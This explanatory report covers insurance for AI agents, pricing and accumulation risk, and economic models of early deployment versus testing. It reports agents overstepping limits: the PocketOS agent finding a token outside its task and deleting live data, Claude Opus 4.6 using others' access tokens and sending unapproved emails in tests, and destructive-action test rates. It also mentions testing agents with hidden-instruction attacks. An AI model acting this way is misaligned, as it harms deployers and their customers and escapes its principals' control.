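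Even a company with several policies can find that none clearly applies. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM published a report with four scenarios: a payment fraud using deepfakes, a data breach, a defective output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider. Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the two firms described each scenario as involving different policies but didn't identify which ones.

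### Policies that cover AI by name

Affirmative coverage is insurance that expressly covers AI losses on stated terms. Some insurers add it to an existing policy, usually a cyber policy, while others sell it separately. The table shows examples, mostly from a catalogue by Leung and colleagues. The details of Prime One come from Cowbell, the insurer that sells it.

| Policy | What it covers | Terms |
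|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | A vendor's guarantee that its AI will perform as promised | On sale since 2018 |
| Armilla AI liability | Claims over AI errors, including false outputs | Launched April 2025, limit raised to $25 million in January 2026 |
| AIUC AI liability | Harm caused by agents | Launched July 2025, limit of $50 million, linked to an audit |
| Testudo AI liability | AI liability for mid-sized companies | On sale since January 2026 |
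| HSB AI liability | AI liability for small businesses | On sale since March 2026 |
| Cowbell Prime One | Cyber losses, expressly including AI incidents | Limit of $10 million, for companies with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion |
| Cowbell AI liability | Own losses and other people's claims | Launched November 2026, for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents |

The newest policy fits the PocketOS deletion better than ordinary cyber insurance does. Its triggers include an agent exceeding its authorised scope or acting without a required approval, unauthorised disclosure of data, unsafe or inaccurate outputs, manipulation by an attacker and algorithmic discrimination (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). The policyholder doesn't have to show that anyone broke in.

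Munich Re's product protects deployers indirectly. A vendor might promise that its agent will process 98% of invoices correctly and agree to compensate customers if it doesn't. Munich Re then reimburses the vendor for what it pays them. The deployer thus gets compensation that the vendor's standard terms would normally rule out. The arrangement suits gradual failures, such as a model that becomes less accurate as the invoices it processes change, but helps much less with a single disastrous action.

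Cowbell sells both its policies on a non-admitted basis, so it doesn't need the usual state approval for their wording and prices and can change them quickly as AI agents change. But if a non-admitted insurer fails, state guarantee funds generally don't protect its customers.

Buyers should also be careful with insurers' public descriptions of their cover. Leung and colleagues found that AIUC publicly claimed to cover 44 of the 55 threats in their study, Armilla 30 and Munich Re 12. They did not examine the contracts, and they expect that a study of the actual wording would find substantially less cover.

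A $25 million limit would be ample for a company like PocketOS, but Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times the limits now on sale. They also describe the policies as expensive, hard to get and often narrow. Insurers commonly exclude large outages at the companies that supply the underlying models. In a Geneva Association survey they cite, more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for cover tailored to generative AI. That shows there is demand, but insurers may not be able to profit at that price.

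Claims experience is even scarcer than capacity. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no set of closed insurance claims involving agents yet existed. Until one does, a buyer can't check how insurers interpret a phrase like "exceeds its authorised scope" when deciding whether to pay a claim.

### From questionnaire to monitoring

An underwriter, who decides whether to insure an applicant and on what terms, would probably start by sending Harrow a questionnaire about whether the order agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much a human checks, and who at Harrow is responsible for it. Trout and colleagues suggest testing whether the responsible person can explain the "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, accessing private data, and communicating with outsiders or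 making important changes. Harrow's agent breaks this rule because it reads customers' emails, searches the order database and edits orders.

Applicants often misunderstand questionnaires and sometimes lie on them, so the underwriter may also want an independent audit. AIUC publishes a standard for agents, AIUC-1, and revises it every quarter. To get a certificate, a company must have specified safeguards and reach set scores in tests by an outside evaluator, who repeats the tests quarterly. To limit false answers, for example, the standard calls for filters that check an agent's output against its sources. ISO 42001, a management standard from the unrelated International Organization for Standardization, doesn't mention false answers specifically. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework does, but only recommends safeguards. AIUC-1 is therefore more useful to an underwriter, though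 it takes more work to comply with and changes often.

AIUC writes the standard, arranges the audits and sells the insurance. It argues that insurance gives customers a financial reason to be safe (Fortune, 2025). Combining these roles could also give AIUC a reason to certify strictly, since lax certificates would lead to claims. But Leung and colleagues list AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies using other insurers' money. Such firms typically earn commission on each sale, so unless AIUC shares in the losses, it stands to lose less from a lax certificate than those insurers do.

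Testers can then run the agent itself on realistic orders to see how often it fails, attack it with hidden instructions to see how much damage it can do, or feed one agent's corrupted output to others to see whether the error spreads. These tests can show that one agent is safer than another, but they are much worse at measuring how often rare, serious failures happen. If an agent completes 10,000 test actions without a serious failure, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails seriously no more than about three times in 10,000. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a year could therefore still have about three serious failures a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million actions without a serious failure.

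For the price, Trout and colleagues propose a formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next two factors adjust for the agent's safeguards and the deployer's industry. The last is an extra charge for failures that hit many customers at once.

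In the earlier $2 million example, Harrow bore $1.45 million after its vendors relied on their contracts. Suppose its insurer would pay all of that, the agent causes such a loss once in a million actions, and it takes 10,000 actions a year. The expected claim is $14,500 a year. With an accumulation factor of 1.25, a margin of 20% and no other adjustments, the premium is $14,500 × 1.25 / 0.8, or about $22,700. If the true failure rate were three times as high, the premium should be about $68,000, but the tests described above couldn't show which rate was correct.

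After selling a policy, the insurer needs to know whether the agent has changed. Model developers and cloud providers could report which model a customer is using, whether it has turned off safety filters and how often its agent takes high-impact actions, much as a device in a car reports how someone drives. The start-up Harbor plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Snape's *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (2026) reports that the broker Lockton has warned that agents making transactions on their own could change how insurers price risk, because human safeguards become less effective.

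### Pricing from agents' action logs

Xu and colleagues tested whether insurers could set prices from the logs of what agents do. They treat each task as a separate risk because the damage depends heavily on the setting. Fixed rules classify every action in the log and score it on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain its outcome is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly the agent is responsible. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an agent that only reads files scores zero.

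The rules then combine the scores with information about the customer to estimate the expected claim:

p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

An insurer bases the premium on the expected claim, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by the average payout and discounted for doubt about whether the agent was responsible. The payout is the loss above the customer's deductible, up to the policy limit, minus the share that the customer keeps. If the loss would be $300,000, the deductible is $50,000, the limit is $200,000 and the customer keeps 10%, the insurer would pay at most $180,000. With a 2% chance of a claim and a factor of 0.9 for doubt about responsibility, the expected claim is $3,240. The insurer then adds a charge for overheads and another based on the average of the worst 5% of losses.

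A simulation covered 25,000 tasks for four types of customer. When the insurer charged everyone the same price for the same product, its price was wrong by $17,700 on average. Using the logs to set prices reduced the average error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000.

That improvement is weak evidence of how accurate such prices would be in practice. The simulation's losses came from the researchers' own rules, and the price reflected what the agent had done in the task, whereas an insurer must normally quote before the agent starts. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are sensible but not that the dollar amounts are right. The researchers present the results as a comparison of pricing methods, not as rates an insurer could charge.

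In a test on 5,000 real logs from coding agents, the scoring method was given pairs of runs, one that went wrong and one that didn't. It ranked the bad run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. A neural network was right about 68% of the time, but an insurer would find its scores harder to explain to a customer who disputed the price. Either would be a weak basis for large differences in premiums.

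The logs may be more valuable for preventing losses than for pricing them. Accurate prices left the worst losses as large as before, because a premium only changes who pays. The researchers also tried stopping an agent for review when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. On 1,000 real coding logs, with losses again estimated by the rules, these reviews cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but had to review 51.3% of tasks instead of 18.8%.

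Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined role, meaning set tasks and restricted permissions, because an insurer needs comparable logs to learn from. This rules out some of the agents that deployers most need to insure. The PocketOS agent had a routine task in a test environment but caused damage by searching elsewhere for a token.

### Losses that strike together

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, because a large insurer can then predict its total claims quite well. Accumulation risk is the chance that one fault hits many customers at once. In every row of the table below, each firm has a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million. The middle row assumes a 0.1% annual chance of a shared failure that hits every firm, and the rest of the risk is independent. The standard deviation measures how much the total typically differs from its expected value.

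| How losses occur | 1,000 firms: expected total | 1,000 firms: standard deviation | 10,000 firms: expected total | 10,000 firms: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $10 million | $3 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Mostly independently | $10 million | $31 million | $100 million | $313 million |
| All together | $10 million | $100 million | $100 million | $995 million |

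With independent losses, an insurer that grows from 1,000 to 10,000 customers has ten times the expected claims but only about three times the uncertainty. Even a small chance of a shared failure takes away this advantage. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the limit: as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

q(1 − q)(M − m)²,

where q is the chance of a shared failure, M the average loss per customer in a year when it happens, and m the average in other years. In the middle row this gives a standard deviation of about $31,000 per firm, however many firms the insurer covers.

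That uncertainty makes insurance more expensive. To be sure of paying 1,000 firms after a shared failure, the insurer would need $1 billion. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, their return would cost $50,000 per firm, on top of an expected claim of $10,000. In practice, an insurer would buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or promise to pay less.

Shared failures are plausible because so many agents depend on the same few models. A developer can change a model's behaviour for all its customers at once. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Security researchers also found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. A court ruling can also make thousands of companies liable at once for something they had assumed was safe. But many companies that build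 agents have a backup model developer, and Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is still low or manageable. Most agents do fairly narrow work, and nobody has yet reported a major loss from a shared flaw.

Insurers mostly manage the risk by setting low limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. Leung and colleagues found no product that publicly offered to cover a model failure affecting many policyholders. These exclusions protect insurers from the losses they are least able to bear, but deployers must then bear those losses and can rarely recover much from the model developer. The exclusions are also hard to apply. To decide whether the model or Harrow's instructions caused its agent to merge the wrong orders, an investigator might have to rerun the task on the bare model, which would require detailed logs.

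Even for a single deployer, the payout can depend on whether the insurer counts the losses as one or many. Suppose a faulty agent overcharges 400 customers by $2,000 each, and the policy has a $25,000 deductible for each loss. The insurer pays $775,000 if it treats the $800,000 total as one loss, but nothing if it treats each customer's overcharge as a separate loss, because each is below the deductible.

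### Whether premiums make deployers safer

A premium can encourage care if it falls when the deployer takes precautions. The confirmation step would halve the risk from Harrow's agent, so a discount that fully reflected the lower risk would be 50%. The step costs $3,000 a year. A 10% discount on the $22,700 premium would save Harrow about $2,300, less than the step costs, while a 25% discount would save about $5,700. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers up to about 40%.

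If the insurer gives no discount for the step, insurance can make Harrow less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Without insurance, the step would be worth buying because it would save Harrow an expected $7,250 a year. With full insurance at a fixed price, Harrow would still pay the $3,000, but the insurer would get the saving. Insurers usually respond by making the customer bear part of each loss. Harrow would have to bear at least 41% before the step paid for itself again, so a small deductible wouldn't be enough.

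Adverse selection is a different problem. If an insurer can't tell which customers are riskier, those with the highest risks tend to buy the most insurance. Suppose half of all deployers are careful and have expected claims of $5,000 a year, while the other half have expected claims of $25,000. An insurer that charges everyone $15,000 will break even only if both groups buy. If the careful firms won't pay more than $9,000, they leave, and the price has to rise to $25,000. The low-risk customers in Xu and colleagues' simulation left for the same reason. Audits and tests can prevent this by letting careful firms prove they deserve a lower price.

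Audits cost money, and an insurer that skips them can offer a cheaper, less troublesome policy. It may gain customers for several years before the claims arrive. Trout and colleagues argue that this happened in cyber insurance, where competition kept insurers from demanding basic protections such as a second login step until ransomware losses surged in 2020 and 2021. Premiums then jumped. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to insist on minimum standards, which could work because cyber insurers pass about half their premiums to reinsurers. This would also benefit AIUC if reinsurers chose its standard, AIUC-1.

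The evidence from cyber insurance is mixed. In a survey of German businesses cited in the same study, losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have helped limit losses, but firms that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and insurers may have turned away the riskiest firms. The most successful quarter of large American cyber insurers paid out an average of 29% of premiums in claims and related costs, far below the market average. That could reflect better advice to customers, better selection of them or higher prices. According to the study, scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurance has improved security.

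Even an accurate premium reflects only the losses that the policy pays for. In the $2 million example, Harrow's terms of sale left its customers with $550,000 of the damage. The insurer won't have to pay that money, so it has no reason to include it in the price. Insurance can also increase deployment, because a firm that feared a ruinous loss may go ahead once it can buy cover. If each agent becomes half as likely to fail but firms run three times as many, expected harm rises by half.

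Insurers also lack the data to know which precautions deserve a discount. Suppose a confirmation step cuts a firm's annual chance of a serious loss from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference from claims alone, at the usual level of statistical significance, an insurer would need a year of claims data on about 4,700 firms with the step and 4,700 without it. Few insurers could quickly gather that many comparable customers without pooling their claims, and by the time they did, many of those customers would be running different agents.

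## When early deployment is worth its risk as a way to learn

Courts and insurers both lack evidence of how often agents fail, and much of that evidence can come only from use. Early deployment might therefore be worth some losses for what people learn from it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) argues that if people discover AI's harms only by using it, society should often adopt it sooner. But in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that harms become known over time regardless of how many people use the technology, and conclude that society should adopt it slowly. Both papers consider what is best for society rather than for the deploying firm, and they cover AI in general rather than autonomous agents specifically.

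### Learning by use

Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a planner who cares about everyone chooses a level of adoption, x, between 0 (nobody uses the technology) and 1 (everybody does). Each unit of use brings a benefit b. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and then each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. (These symbols are unrelated to Choi's.) If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability x, so a half-scale trial has an even chance of exposing the harm and full use always exposes it. The planner then chooses again for the second period, discounting its value by a factor δ.

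Without any learning, the planner would adopt only if b exceeded μd. With b = 1 and d = 3, the chance of harm, μ, would have to be below one-third.

Now suppose society can stop using the technology if it proves harmful. Full use brings b − μd on average in the first period. In the second, the planner either stops, and gets nothing more, or continues safely and gets b. The total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

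which is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

The 2024 draft has a minus sign in this denominator, but the total above gives a plus sign. With δ = 0.9, the threshold is 1.9/3.9, or about 0.49. The chance to learn raises the highest acceptable risk from 33% to 49%.

At μ = 0.4, full use loses 0.2 in the first period and gains 0.54 in the second, for a net gain of 0.34. The deployer accepts the early loss to find out whether to continue.

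In this example, a small trial is worse than no trial. If only 10% of people use the technology, they have a 10% chance of exposing a harm that exists, so a trial that reveals no harm barely reassures the planner, who still wouldn't expand use. A trial with less than 25% of people can't change that decision, and a trial needs about 35% to be better than not adopting the technology.

The result also depends on how long the lesson stays useful. At μ = 0.4, full use is worthwhile only if the second period counts for more than a third as much as the first. A finding about passwords that let an agent delete live data would probably meet this condition because it applies to any agent, but a finding about one agent's behavior might not if a new model replaces that agent within months.

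### Adoption that cannot be undone

The calculation changes if society has to keep whatever it adopts in the first period. If harm appears, the existing users are stuck with it and lose d − b per unit. If none appears, everyone adopts, provided the trial was large enough to be reassuring. The total is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The last term is the value of learning. It is zero when nobody uses the technology, because nobody learns anything, and zero again when everybody does, because nobody can act on the lesson. The best scale is

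x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b)),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and the total is positive. At μ = 0.3 the best scale is about 0.59, which is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full adoption. At μ = 0.4 even the best partial trial loses 0.09, so the planner should not adopt. Gans's draft allows some adoption here because it doesn't compare the partial trial with no trial. Its formula also contains a slip that would put the best scale at μ = 0.3 at 0.77.

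The table shows the best first-period choice at several levels of risk, with its value over both periods.

| Chance of harm | No learning possible | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full adoption, 0.76 | Full adoption, 1.12 | Full adoption, 0.76 |
| 30% | Full adoption, 0.19 | Full adoption, 0.73 | Scale of 0.59, 0.28 |
| 35% | None | Full adoption, 0.54 | Scale of 0.46, 0.09 |
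| 40% | None | Full adoption, 0.34 | None |
| 50% | None | None | None |

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn can lead a planner to adopt less or more. At a 30% risk, a planner who would otherwise adopt fully limits adoption to keep some users out of danger. At a 35% risk, a planner who would otherwise refuse runs a trial.

Limiting the damage partly substitutes for learning about it. With a 30% risk and reversible adoption, full use is worth 0.73, of which 0.54 comes from the chance to learn. If better backups cut the damage d from 3 to 2, full use is worth 1.03, but only 0.27 of that comes from learning. Gans concludes that a government that invests heavily in reducing harm has less reason to speed up adoption in order to learn.

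### When deployers keep failures to themselves

Gans's planner hears about every harm that use exposes. In practice, the deployer often hears first and can stay silent. The following calculation is an extension that does not appear in Gans's paper. Suppose only a share r of the harms that use exposes becomes known to the people who decide about further adoption. If everyone adopts, and continues unless bad news arrives, the total is

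(1 + δ)(b − μd) + δμr(d − b).

The first term is the value of using the technology in both periods regardless, and the second is the value of being able to stop. At μ = 0.4 the total is −0.38 + 0.72r, so full adoption is worthwhile only when r exceeds about 0.53. If decision makers hear of a smaller share of the harms, the trial's harm to society outweighs the value of what it teaches, even though someone discovers every harm.

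Riskier technologies need more disclosure to justify early deployment. With a 35% chance of harm, r has to exceed only about 0.15, but with a 45% chance it has to exceed 0.82. These thresholds depend on invented values of b, d and δ, so regulators couldn't use them as targets. Still, it follows from the model that partial secrecy can defeat the case for early deployment.

Secrecy also makes a lack of reported harm misleading. A period of full use with no reported harm would prove the technology safe if decision makers would hear of every harm. If they would hear of only half, it would lower the chance of harm only from 40% to 25%. People who mistake the second situation for the first will expand use too confidently.

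### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, which they define broadly as the discovery that it has many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random at a rate of h per year. Each year without one makes people slightly more optimistic, and the belief changes according to

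dμ/dt = −hμ(1 − μ).

In the main example, the belief μ starts at 20% and h is 5% a year, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. The belief initially falls by 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.8 percentage points a year. It reaches about 13% after ten years and 3% after forty. The number of sectors using the technology doesn't appear in the equation, so society learns just as quickly if nobody adopts it.

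Gradual adoption is best in this model because each sector using the new technology has a 50% chance of being stuck with it if disaster strikes. A sector should switch only when the extra output it would get now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck, which is the current risk of disaster times the chance of being stuck times the lasting loss. As years pass without a disaster, the risk falls and the new technology's advantage grows, so switching becomes worthwhile for one sector after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

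Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that the old technology grows by 2% a year and that damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The best path takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every sector if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Their formula implies that the faster-growing technology should start spreading after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18, but that the slower-growing one should have reached more sectors after about year 22.

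Faster growth delays full adoption for two reasons. First, damage is proportional to the technology's capability, so a technology that improves quickly also becomes dangerous quickly. Second, when most of the benefit lies in the distant future, the loss from a short delay is small compared with the loss from a disaster that keeps growing and can't be escaped.

The result reverses if damage doesn't grow with capability. In their 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman show that when a disaster would do a fixed amount of damage, faster growth calls for faster adoption. In the 2024 version, they find the same for sectors where damage is smaller than output. Choi's deployment paradox depends on a similar assumption, and here too a firm can weaken the effect by restricting what its agent can access.

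Firms adopt too fast in this model because they apply the same test but count only the damage they would suffer themselves. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, firms count the square root of the true figure, so they treat damage of four times output as two times output. By the model's formula, these firms would adopt the slower technology everywhere after roughly 30 years and the faster one after roughly 40.

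Firms in different sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI that spreads disinformation, and so adopt it early, even if the effect on democracy were disastrous. A tax at the same rate for every sector can slow adoption but can't change the order, whereas regulators can change it by keeping the most dangerous sectors from adopting AI until the risk has fallen.

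### How far the models disagree

The two papers give different advice mainly because they assume different ways of learning. Acemoglu and Lensman choose their assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also acknowledge that society might learn from early adoption, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans accepts that laboratory tests could be the cheapest way to learn if they are accurate enough.

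What one firm learns from time can also be what another learned from use. A wholesaler that waited through 2026 could read about the PocketOS deletion without deploying anything, but PocketOS had to run an agent for the deletion to happen. Acemoglu and Lensman's equation may therefore describe a cautious firm quite well. It can't describe all firms together when the harm appears only in use, because if they all waited, none would learn. Any single firm may still prefer to let others deploy first.

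### Laboratory tests and small trials

Gans's model can also be used to compare early use with laboratory testing. Suppose tests would expose a harm with probability L before anyone used the technology. If the planner waits one period for the results and then adopts unless the tests find harm, the value at μ = 0.4 is −0.18 + 0.72L. This is higher than the 0.34 from full reversible use when L exceeds about 0.72. Testing can therefore be the better choice even if it is less accurate than use, because it spares people the first period's losses.

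If adoption is irreversible, early use is worth nothing at this level of risk, so waiting is worthwhile when tests catch more than a quarter of harms. Secrecy also lowers the share of harms that tests must catch to justify waiting. If only 60% of the harms found in use become known, full reversible use is worth 0.05, and tests that catch a third of harms are worth slightly more.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a third option, in which a developer releases a system to a limited group before deciding on full release. In their model, a trial with m users reveals the system's effects with probability (m/κ)^a, where κ is the number of users needed to reveal them with certainty and a is less than 1. If κ is 100,000 and a is one-half, a trial with 1,000 users has a 10% chance of revealing the effects, compared with 1% under Gans's proportional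 rule.

Small trials look much better under this assumption. In the earlier example with μ = 0.4, a trial with 5% of users that was sure to reveal any harm would be worth 0.53, compared with 0.34 for full use. Even if those users could never go back, the trial would still be worth 0.49.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. But his formal model gives little support to small trials of a reversible technology, because they detect too little. The advice makes sense if small trials reveal a disproportionately large share of the harms, which is plausible for agents. A password that grants too much access is as easy to find with one agent as with a thousand, but a failure that happens once in a million actions is harder to find with one.

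Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that regulators either allow full release at once or require a limited trial and use its results to approve or withdraw the system. They prefer this to making developers pay for harm afterwards, because a developer who believes a dangerous product is safe will expect to pay almost nothing. Their example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026 before wider release. Such a group probably includes more security experts than a typical customer base, so the trial may miss failures that only careless users would trigger.

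Regulators may not know in advance how much a trial will reveal. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, recommend a limit on use that changes as evidence arrives, with no extra tax on use below that limit. They show that this gives the regulator the best result it can guarantee, however the firm learns. A regulator or a large customer could limit an agent's permissions in the same way, for instance by allowing refunds up to $50 at first and raising the limit after each audited quarter.

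### Which agent harms can be undone

In these models, adoption is reversible if society can stop using a technology and so stop the damage. This is separate from whether a firm can repair the damage already done. Railway restored PocketOS's data, but that could not undo the disruption to the rental firms on Saturday. In Gans's terms, a backup lowers d, but it does not make adoption reversible. That depends on being able to switch off the agent and return to the old way of working.

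Most deployers can switch off an agent in minutes by cancelling its passwords, but returning to the old way of working may take much longer. If Harrow has dismissed its order clerks, it can't process orders by hand the next morning. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to remove language models even after learning that they harm students. Some harms also continue after the agent stops, and these count as irreversible adoption in the model.

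The table gives a rough judgement for several kinds of agent failure.

| Failure | After the agent is off | Where people are likely to discover it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Recoverable if a separate copy survives | Tests on a copy of the live system |
| Mistaken payments or orders | Often recoverable if someone notices quickly | Tests with realistic orders, then small live trials |
| Leaked customer data | Damage can continue for years | Staged attacks before release |
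| Published attack on a person | Copies may remain | Tests of the model, but the target sees it first in live use |
| Small, repeated invoice errors | No new errors, but old ones need tracing | Long use with regular audits |
| Loss of staff who knew the old process | Slow and costly to repair | Years of use |

Very few of the actions in Anthropic's usage records looked irreversible, but the records count actions and don't measure the damage each one does. They therefore don't show that nearly all agent use belongs in the reversible column of Gans's model. The PocketOS deletion was a single command. A firm's agent can take thousands of harmless steps and then cause an irreversible loss with one more.

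This favours deploying agents early where firms can stop them and repair the damage, and testing longer where they can't. Harrow could let its agent suggest changes to orders while clerks still approve them, and keep the clerks until the agent has worked through a busy season. It would have to pay for both the agent and the clerks during that time to keep the decision reversible.

### What tests before release can find

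Developers' own tests find some agent harms before customers suffer them. The American Bazaar reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes found and used other people's access tokens and sent emails without approval. The PocketOS agent, which ran on the same model, misused a token in much the same way.

The laboratory result didn't prevent the deletion, for reasons Gans's model leaves out. His planner stops using a technology as soon as a harm is discovered, but Anthropic sold its AI model, and customers could decide how to guard against the behaviour. Tests of the AI model also couldn't show how PocketOS stored its tokens or how Railway handled deletions. The combination of all three caused the damage, and only someone who tested them together could have foreseen it.

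Results also vary greatly with the design of the test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time in a test of destructive actions on live systems, while the older Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25% of the time. In a different test, where testers wrote the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%. Newer models did better in both tests, but a deployer can't use either result to determine how often its own agent will delete something, because testers choose situations that invite failure and it is unknown how often those situations arise in real work.

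Tests can also miss a category of behaviour until someone thinks to look for it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes trial tests in which the model operated ordinary programs through their windows and menus. In these tests, Anthropic found kinds of misuse that were rare or absent when the model only exchanged text. The previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results, so the weakness had carried over without anyone noticing.

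In that case a laboratory found the problem late, but with no known victim. Widespread use hadn't exposed it earlier, perhaps because few people had tried such requests, or because those who succeeded had no reason to report it. Gans assumes that full use always reveals a harm. That is reasonable for a deleted database, whose owner notices within minutes, but much less so for misuse, where the only person who knows may be the one who wanted the result.

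## Why firms wait for others to deploy first

A planner acting for everyone can order a trial, but a firm acting for itself may prefer to wait and learn from a competitor's trial. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) gives an example from aviation. After a series of incidents raised suspicions that lithium-ion batteries were causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to older nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350. Airbus benefited from Boeing's experience without sharing the cost, which economists call free-riding. If every firm hopes to free-ride, there may be too few trials for anyone to learn from.

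### Two firms and one risky agent

Suppose Harrow and a rival wholesaler are considering the same kind of agent. As in the earlier examples, it brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it does damage of 3 per period. The firms multiply second-period results by 0.9. Assume for now that each firm bears all the damage its own agent does, and that both firms learn whether the agent is harmful once either has used it for one period.

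Deploying at once is therefore still worth 0.34, because the firm expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and to gain 0.54 in the second from continuing if the agent proves safe. A firm that waits while the other deploys gets the 0.54 without the early loss. If both wait, neither learns anything. The risk is still 40% in the second period, so neither deploys then, and both get 0.

| | Rival deploys | Rival waits |
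|---|---|---|
| Harrow deploys | 0.34 each | Harrow 0.34, rival 0.54 |
| Harrow waits | Harrow 0.54, rival 0.34 | 0 each |

Each firm would rather deploy than have neither do so, but would most like the other to deploy while it waits. If they could agree in advance, one would deploy and the other would wait, for a combined value of 0.88. If they can't agree and have no other way to settle who goes first, the natural prediction is a symmetric equilibrium, in which each deploys with the same probability q. A firm will choose at random only if deploying, worth 0.34, and waiting, worth 0.54q, have the same value, so q is about 0.63. Managers don't actually choose at random, but a rival that can't see Harrow's budget or the mood of its board may put the probability that Harrow deploys at about that level.

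The chance that neither firm deploys is then 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14%. The chance that both deploy, each taking the same risk to learn the same thing, is 40%. The combined value falls by 0.20 to 0.68. Cases where neither deploys account for 0.12 of that loss, and duplicated trials account for 0.08.

The more firms there are, the more likely it is that none of them deploys. With ten firms, each deploys with a probability of only about 10%, and the chance that none does rises to 33%.

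### Learning from successes and from accidents

The two-period example leaves out the possibility that one firm's trial will lead others to start their own. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) includes this possibility in a two-armed bandit model, where several players repeatedly choose between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one with an unknown payoff. Everyone sees everyone's results, so information is a public good and each player has a reason to free-ride. But a player who tries the risky option now may get good results that lead others to try it later, and can then learn from their trials. Bolton and Harris call this the encouragement effect. In their model, it offsets only part of the free-riding, so players still experiment too little.

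*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) shows that the encouragement effect can disappear if one success settles the question. In one of its examples, health authorities must decide how many patients should get a new drug. A bad drug never works, so the first cure proves the drug good and every authority adopts it. An authority that gets this result has nothing more to learn from trials elsewhere, so it has no reason to go on testing for longer than it would alone.

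The formulas of Keller and colleagues show how much waiting for others reduces experimentation. Suppose the old option pays 1 a year, while a good new one pays 3 a year on average, in lump sums that arrive about once a year. The discount rate is 10%, and the new option initially has a 50% chance of being good. Two firms acting together would give up after about 3.7 firm-years of trials without a success. Acting separately, they would give up after about 3.1, the same as a single firm. They would also take longer to reach that point, because each slows its own trials to let the other do more. Firms do better in this model if they take turns, and *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) reports that people who played the game in a laboratory did so.

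Accidents work differently from successes, because a lack of accidents is mildly good news while a lack of successes is bad news. Keller and Rady's 2015 model covers a risky machine that may or may not be prone to breakdowns. To apply it to agents, suppose that a harmful agent causes an accident costing 3 about once a year, that a safe agent never does, and that working without an agent costs 1 a year more than using a safe one. The discount rate is again 10%. Their formulas then give these results for two firms:

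| Chance that the agent is harmful | Best for both firms together | What they do separately |
|---|---|---|
| Below 49% | Both deploy fully | Both deploy fully |
| 49% to 87% | Both deploy fully | Each uses the agent for part of its work |
| 87% to 91% | Both deploy fully | Neither deploys |
| Above 91% | Neither deploys | Neither deploys |

The thresholds are high because the first accident ends the trial, while a safe agent saves money every year. They would be lower if an accident cost more or if firms couldn't stop afterwards. The percentages are less informative than the pattern, in which optimistic firms deploy at once and firms free-ride only when they have serious doubts.

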